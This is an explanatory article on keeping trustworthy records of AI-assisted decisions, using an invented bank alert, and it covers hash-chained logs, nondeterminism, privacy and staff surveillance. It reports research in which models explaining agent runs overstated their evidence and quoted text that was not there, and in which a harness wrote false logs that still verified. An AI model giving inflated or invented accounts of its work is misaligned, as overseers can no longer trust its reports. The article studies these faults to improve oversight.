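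Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted events in 2,000 trials, and the verifier detected the tampering every time. He points out that this follows from the log's design, so the trials mainly show that the code works. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds, and verifying 100,000 events took 1.2 seconds.

At these speeds, a forger who controls the storage can change an entry and rebuild the rest of the chain in seconds. Giving the latest fingerprint to an outsider makes the change detectable. If the bank had sent the fingerprint 149 to its external auditor that evening, a rebuilt chain ending in 744 would not match it.

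The outside copy also protects the end of the log. If someone deletes entry 3, the first two entries still verify, even though the escalation is gone. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a filter for AI assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges this limit in its own hash chain. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying a chain can confirm that nobody has cut the trail short, but this is true only if the auditor knows from another source how the trail should end.

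### Entries that were false or missing from the start

A hash chain protects whatever the software wrote, true or false. The program that runs an agent, called its harness, usually writes the agent's log too. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding a hash chain to a coding agent's harness and making the harness write false logs. The chain verified in all 28 runs, although the harness had left out the model's reply in 14 of them and added a sentence the model never produced in the other 14.

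Gaps can also appear without dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one action per reply. When a model requested several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single action, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. For this or a similar reason, the logs from 19 of 28 runs lacked some of the model's requests, though each log looked complete and orderly.

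Dai and colleagues detected altered logs much better by comparing them with a second log than by having them read carefully. They changed one item in each of 115 logs. The language model that best told the two kinds apart, of three they tried, flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the untouched ones, while a panel of people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers had also kept their own log, outside the harness, of everything that passed between it and the model. By comparing the two logs, they found 64 of 66 alterations in one set of runs, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs.

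A bank could apply this to its analyst's check. If the alert tool is the only evidence that she looked up last year's deposits, that evidence is only as reliable as the tool. The bank's account system can log the same lookup independently. A supervisor who finds the lookup in both logs, at the same minute, has much better reason to believe it happened.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, turns the idea into a method for testing firms' claims about their systems. Before anyone can check a claim such as "a person approves every external email", the firm has to state the exact policy, the period, the records that would settle the claim and who writes each one. In an invented case, an agent's log has a valid signature but lists three emails, while the mail gateway's log lists four. Nobody can tell from these two logs who sent the fourth. For another email, someone had clicked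 to confirm in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions had no matching permission, so the email broke the policy.

Even a valid permission would not show what the approver had understood. The analyst's click on "reject" has the same weakness, so her record also needs a description of the check in her own words.

Zhao notes that the EU AI Act requires logging but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI logging, was still a final draft in September 2026. For now, a firm has to work out which questions it should be able to answer from its logs.

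### Why the prompt cannot replace the output

Rerunning a saved prompt is a poor substitute for keeping the output, because the model may have been withdrawn and the sources the system searched may have changed. If the bank reran the restaurant alert a year later with access to the live account, the model would also receive a year of new deposits. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes such a live rerun from one that uses a frozen copy of the original data. Only a rerun on frozen data tests whether the model would produce the same output from the same evidence.

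Freezing the data can take some care. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, logged the version of the document collection and the passages their system retrieved. They also fixed the order in which passages reached the model, because a different order could change the answer.

Even with the same model and data, sampling (the partly random choice of each token) can change the answer. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In practice, the same prompt often gives different text on different runs even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token and the text should be identical.

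In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave one large open-weight model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

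The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves it there. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch affects that order. The answer to one person's prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server was. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text then continues from a different word.

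Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change made a job that normally took 26 seconds take 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version, which can also repeat randomly sampled text if the user saves the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. A bank that runs its own model could therefore get repeatable outputs if it accepts slower processing, but a bank that uses a supplier's service mostly can't. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and provides a seed setting and a system fingerprint to help users track changes. The seed and fingerprint are worth logging,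 but they don't guarantee the same text.

Measurements on other models vary widely. Khatchadourian and Franco ran each test 16 times at temperature zero. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave identical outputs every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, which has 120 billion, had a consistency rate of 12.5%. The researchers work at IBM, which made one of the consistent models. They attribute the difference to size and architecture and recommend small models for regulated work.

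That explanation looks too strong. Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs every time from a model almost twice as large by changing only the software that ran it. The study's sixteen outputs were also too few to rule out a true repetition rate as low as 81%, the lower end of its confidence interval. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters still varied in just under a tenth of cases, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4o mini. Choosing a small model may help, but a firm would have to test it on its own server.

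Rerunning a model can reverse its recommendation, which matters more than a change in wording. Khatchadourian tested this on 50 invented compliance alerts, which AI agents could escalate, dismiss or investigate further. Each agent handled each alert three or eight times. Depending on the model, an agent's decisions all matched on 68% to 100% of the alerts. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the Claude models ran at their default temperature instead of zero, so the figures don't rank the models fairly.

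Agreement among a few reruns is weak evidence too. If a model recommends closing an alert 90% of the time and escalating it 10% of the time, three runs will all agree with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³, or 73%. An investigator who got "close" three times could easily believe that the model always recommends closing the alert.

The cases most likely to change when rerun are probably the ones people will later dispute. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical differences between runs hardly affected a token's probability when it was near 0 or 1, but affected it significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. An alert for which the model gives two answers nearly equal probability falls in that middle range.

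The bank therefore has to keep the output itself. A fingerprint can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but the bank cannot use it to recover a lost output. The prompt is still useful for finding out what the model was given.

### A complete record of the restaurant alert

The table below is a complete decision record for the restaurant alert. It includes several items that James Alan Miller recommends in an article for TechTarget, such as what the reviewer saw, what she accepted or rejected and who owned the result. The dates, times and staff numbers are invented.

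| Field | Entry | Later question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question decided | Close alert 20614 or escalate it | What was the analyst deciding, and what did she leave to others? |
| Person responsible | Alerts analyst, staff no. 4471 | Who can explain the decision? |
| Evidence available | 12 cash deposits, 13 August to 11 September 2026, $8,200 to $9,700 each, total $108,000. Earlier account history. No sales figures | What could the bank have known that day? |
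| Tool and version | Alert-drafting tool 3.2, with the supplier's model version and settings | Which other alerts might have the same fault? |
| Prompt and sources | Full prompt saved. It contained the 12 deposits and the word "restaurant", and nothing from 2025 | Could the model have known whether sales were seasonal? |
| Output as shown | "Close, consistent with seasonal sales", on screen at 10:12 | What did the analyst see, and when? |
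| Checks made | Cash deposits for the same dates in 2025, from the account system, 10:16 | Did she test the model's reason, and how can someone repeat the test? |
| Contrary fact | $41,000 in 2025, against $108,000 in 2026 | What conflicted with the output? |
| Decision | Draft rejected. Alert escalated, 14 September 2026, 10:21 | What did she do, and did she follow the AI? |
| Reasons | "A seasonal business should have had a similar month last year. Cash is more than two and a half times as high, and I can't explain the increase." | Why did she decide this? |
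| Remaining uncertainty | "New catering work or a broken card terminal could explain it. I have not compared deposits with daily takings, so I have no view on structuring." | What did she not check or conclude? |
| Reviewer and time | Senior investigator, staff no. 2093, confirmed both totals in the account system, 14 September 2026, 14:05 | Who checked her work, how, and when? |

The analyst types only about 50 words of this record, the reasons and the uncertainty. She can save the lookup and its result with a click if the account system allows it, and software can fill in almost everything else. For an alert that she closes without difficulty, a one-line note with the two figures is still enough.

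The prompt field is the most useful one for improving the tool. The bank can use it to confirm that the model had no figures for 2025, then add them to the prompt and test whether the recommendation changes.

The field for uncertainty protects the restaurant as well as the bank. Without it, an investigator might read the escalation as an accusation of structuring, which the analyst had not made. The investigator can also see from the field that he should start with the daily takings.

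The ICO's *Documentation* also suggests documenting how a model's result is presented to staff, including any measure of uncertainty. The bank should save any colour or confidence score that appeared beside "close", like the traffic lights in the trial with doctors.

### "AI output reviewed, escalated"

If the analyst had done the same work but written only "AI output reviewed, escalated", the decision would have been just as good, but nobody could answer most of the later questions, even with a log of the prompt and output.

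| Question | Poor record alone | Poor record with a full log |
|---|---|---|
| What did she decide? | Escalate | Escalate |
| What did the AI recommend? | No answer | Close |
| What information did the model have? | No answer | The 12 deposits |
| Did she test the model's reason? | No answer | No answer, unless the log covers the account system |
| What fact changed the outcome? | No answer | No answer |
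| What did she leave unchecked? | No answer | No answer |
| Did anyone confirm her figures? | No answer | No answer |

The poor record would also mislead most readers into assuming that the AI had recommended escalating and the analyst had agreed. If the bank used such notes to judge the model, it could count this alert as a success, even though a person had caught the model's mistake.

The investigator who receives the alert would have to repeat the lookup, and he might not think to. The account system's log might show that the analyst opened the 2025 deposits at 10:16. From that he could guess that she had compared the years, but he couldn't tell whether the comparison was her reason or something else on the account had worried her.

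### What it costs to keep such records

Storage is the smallest cost for short drafts. If a bank handles 5,000 alerts a month and saves 20 kilobytes of text for each, the records take up 100 megabytes a month, or 6 gigabytes over five years, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. An agent that reads long documents and takes dozens of steps might generate 5 megabytes per alert, or 1.5 terabytes over five years. A bank can afford that too, but the records become harder to search. Ojewale and colleagues expect busy systems to produce millions of entries and think firms will need software to summarise them and pick out anomalies.

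#### Personal data and deletion

The restaurant owner's deposits are personal data if the business is in her own name, and the record adds a suspicion that may be groundless. Ojewale and colleagues recommend minimising sensitive content and preferring metadata to raw text. That advice conflicts with the need to keep the output, because a bank that followed it too strictly would keep only a fingerprint of the output and not the readable text.

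It would be better to keep the text in a restricted case file and put only its fingerprint in the hash chain. Staff who maintain the log would then never see the owner's name. The firm could also delete the text when the retention period ends, because the GDPR doesn't allow an organisation to keep personal data for longer than it needs them. The chain would still verify after that deletion, whereas removing an entry from the middle of the chain would break it.

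Someone who suspects that an entry contains a certain name and amount can hash that text and compare the result with the fingerprint. The firm can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text before hashing it, provided that it stores the number with the text and deletes both together.

Under the five-year rule, the bank must keep the supporting documents for an alert that leads to a report. For a closed alert, the bank has to weigh its needs against the customer's interest in not having an old suspicion on file. It could reasonably keep the short reason for as long as the account might trigger another alert, and delete the full prompt sooner.

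#### Surveillance of staff

The detail that shows an analyst checked something can also be used to monitor her. A manager could work out from the times in the table that she spent nine minutes on the alert. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers, and want access to the logs to be proportionate and auditable.

Listening to them is practical as well as fair. If managers rank analysts by speed, the nine minutes will count against the analyst who looked up last year's deposits, and her colleagues will learn to approve drafts faster. A minimum time would be no better, since people can leave a screen open. A bank could use timings only to investigate particular cases and to test the review process as a whole, and log each time a manager looks at one person's data. This won't remove the tension, because an independent log of which screens an analyst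 opened is both the best evidence of her check and the most intrusive.

#### Rationales drafted by the model

Having the language model fill in the reasons field takes the least effort, but a reader would learn nothing from it about why the analyst made her decision. When she clicks "escalate", the model generates a paragraph in support. It could have generated an equally fluent paragraph if she had clicked "close".

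Dai and colleagues asked three language models from different companies to explain what had happened in an agent's run and to label the evidence for each point. The share of evidence that the models labelled as independently supported was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that actually was. Between 4% and 15% of the passages they quoted were not in the material. These were logs of coding tasks, but a model that drafts a bank's rationale could make the same mistake and cite its own earlier phrase about seasonal sales as a finding. Having another company's model write the rationale would not be a safe remedy, since all three overrated their evidence.

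Banning AI from the field altogether would also make the work harder for analysts who write slowly or in a second language, because a model can turn their rough notes into clear sentences. Before the model writes anything, the analyst should save the deciding fact, here the $41,000, and her reason in a few words. The model can then tidy the wording, and software can check each figure in the text against the account. The record should keep her original note beside the final version and show who or what wrote each. If the model adds "the customer appears to be structuring deposits", the investigator can see that the analyst never wrote it.
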